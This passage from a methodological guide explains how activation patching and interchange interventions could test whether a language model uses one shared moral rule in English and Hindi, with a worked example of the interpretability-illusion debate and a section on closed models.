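| Means matters equally in both languages and force hardly matters | Means patches work in both directions, training in one language changes the other, and non-moral verdicts hardly move | One shared moral rule |
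| Means matters in English and force matters in Hindi | Means patches change only English verdicts and force patches change only Hindi ones | Separate rules |
| Means changes the log-odds equally, but one language is harsher throughout | Patches move the log-odds equally but change fewer verdicts in one language | One rule with different thresholds |
| Verdicts follow a keyword or harsh wording in both languages | Patches transfer, but they also change non-moral verdicts or stop working without the cue | A shared non-moral cue |
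| Means matters equally in both languages and force hardly matters | Patches work within each language but not between them | Probably the same rule with separate mechanisms |

The last conclusion is less certain than the others because, as with failed edits of facts, the search may have missed something shared.

Real results are likely to be mixed. A transfer ratio of 0.29 might mean that a shared variable has a weak effect everywhere, or that it has a strong effect in hospital stories and none elsewhere. The researcher should look at the results for each setting before averaging them.

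None of these patterns would show that a rule is language-independent, since a shared rule could still be an English one.

### Can these methods find a rule that isn't there?

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping between a network's state and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, then, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states. The mapping can then treat each story separately, much like Block's lookup table, and perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

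They also showed this in an experiment. The model reads a sentence that introduces two friends and says that one of them gave something away, and it has to name the other. Small language models with random weights can't do this, but a flexible mapping still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on them.

The usual reply is to allow only linear mappings, which include the directions in step 4. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's own ability during training. But they admit they can't give a formal reason to prefer linear mappings, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

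Testing on new material is a better defence. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible mapping failed on the new names. A harder test is to find a direction in English factory stories and then test it between Hindi and English hospital stories. The researcher can also repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, the original result is not evidence of a shared moral abstraction.

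*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that even a linear patch can mislead. For example, a layer might hold just two numbers, x and y. In stories where harm is a means, x is 1, and in other stories it is −1, but later layers ignore x. They do respond to y, and a high value would make the model answer "wrong", but y is 0 in every story. The model therefore encodes whether harm is a means but never uses that information.

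Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction, a = (1, 1)/√2. The base story has the state (−1, 0) and the source story has (1, 0). The patch moves the base state along the diagonal until its position on that line matches the source:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Now y is 1, and the verdict changes to "wrong". The researcher would conclude that the model uses its information about means, but the patch has activated a pathway that is inactive in every normal run.

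Makelov and colleagues found this effect in a real language model, within the MLP part of a layer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling it an illusion. They show that the proposed test for illusions can also reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. They add that patches in the disputed layers had an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 4.2%, although the model got 91.6% of the answers right. Patches had reached about 85% in an earlier study of another model.

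The two sides disagree partly about terminology, and their results suggest the same precautions. The researcher should require a high success rate, not just a shift in the average score. Makelov and colleagues think patches to the hidden state that passes between layers are less prone to the problem than patches inside an MLP, and they show one such patch that finds the right direction. It also helps to check whether the patched state resembles any state the model reaches without patching. In the example above, it doesn't, because y is never 1 without the patch. This check matters more for patches between languages, since parts of a Hindi state may be unusual in an English run even when nothing has gone wrong.

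### What if several explanations fit?

More than one algorithm may fit a network, even when the researcher makes no mistakes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks and checked every possible explanation of certain kinds. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, learned to answer yes when exactly one of its two inputs was yes. The researchers tried two algorithms, and both fit the network perfectly, each in several places.

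Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Researchers could require only that an explanation predict what the network does and let people control it, or require it to pass several different kinds of test.

Much of this ambiguity doesn't matter for comparing English and Hindi. Researchers can eliminate candidate rules by testing cases on which the rules' verdicts differ, whatever happens inside the network. If two remaining algorithms reach the same verdicts through different intermediate steps, researchers can still test whether the model uses the same part of the network for both languages.

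The ambiguity about location is more serious because, if the means variable fits in three places, patches might transfer between languages in one and fail in the other two. The researcher should report the transfer results for every place that passed the within-language test, not just the best one. Nobody can check every place in a large model, so a claim that English and Hindi share nothing will always have weaker support than a claim that they share something.

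### Closed models

Many of the most widely used models are closed, so outsiders can send them questions but can't see their hidden states or weights. Independent researchers can generally do only steps 1 and 2 on these models.

Those steps can still show whether means and force affect the model's verdicts to a similar degree in English and Hindi, but not whether the model uses one mechanism for both languages or a separate one for each. Tests on an open model can't settle that, because two models with similar verdicts may work quite differently inside. The developer would have to run the remaining steps or give someone else the access to do so.
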